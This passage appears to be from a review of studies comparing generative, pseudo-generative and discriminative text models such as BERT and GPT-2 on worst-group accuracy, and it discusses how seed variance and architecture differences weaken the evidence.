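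Kasa and colleagues suggest that pseudo-generative models do better because they predict the label directly instead of scoring the whole text. Li, Kumar and Pathak's results do not support this, since their pseudo-generative model was no better than the same network trained only to predict labels. The advantage was also inconsistent in the second study, where worst-group accuracy with pretrained weights was 40.6% for the pseudo-generative GPT-2, 44.8% for BERT and 32.8% for the generative GPT-2.

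Kasa and colleagues trained their text models with a single random seed, so chance could explain part of the 5.5-point gap in worst-group accuracy between BERT and the generative GPT-2 at the large size. Chance is less likely to explain the direction of the gap, because BERT scored higher at all four sizes. But in Li, Kumar and Pathak's tests, two discriminative transformers with different architectures differed by 17.6 points on the same measure, so the gap between BERT and GPT-2 is weak evidence about the effect of the generative objective.
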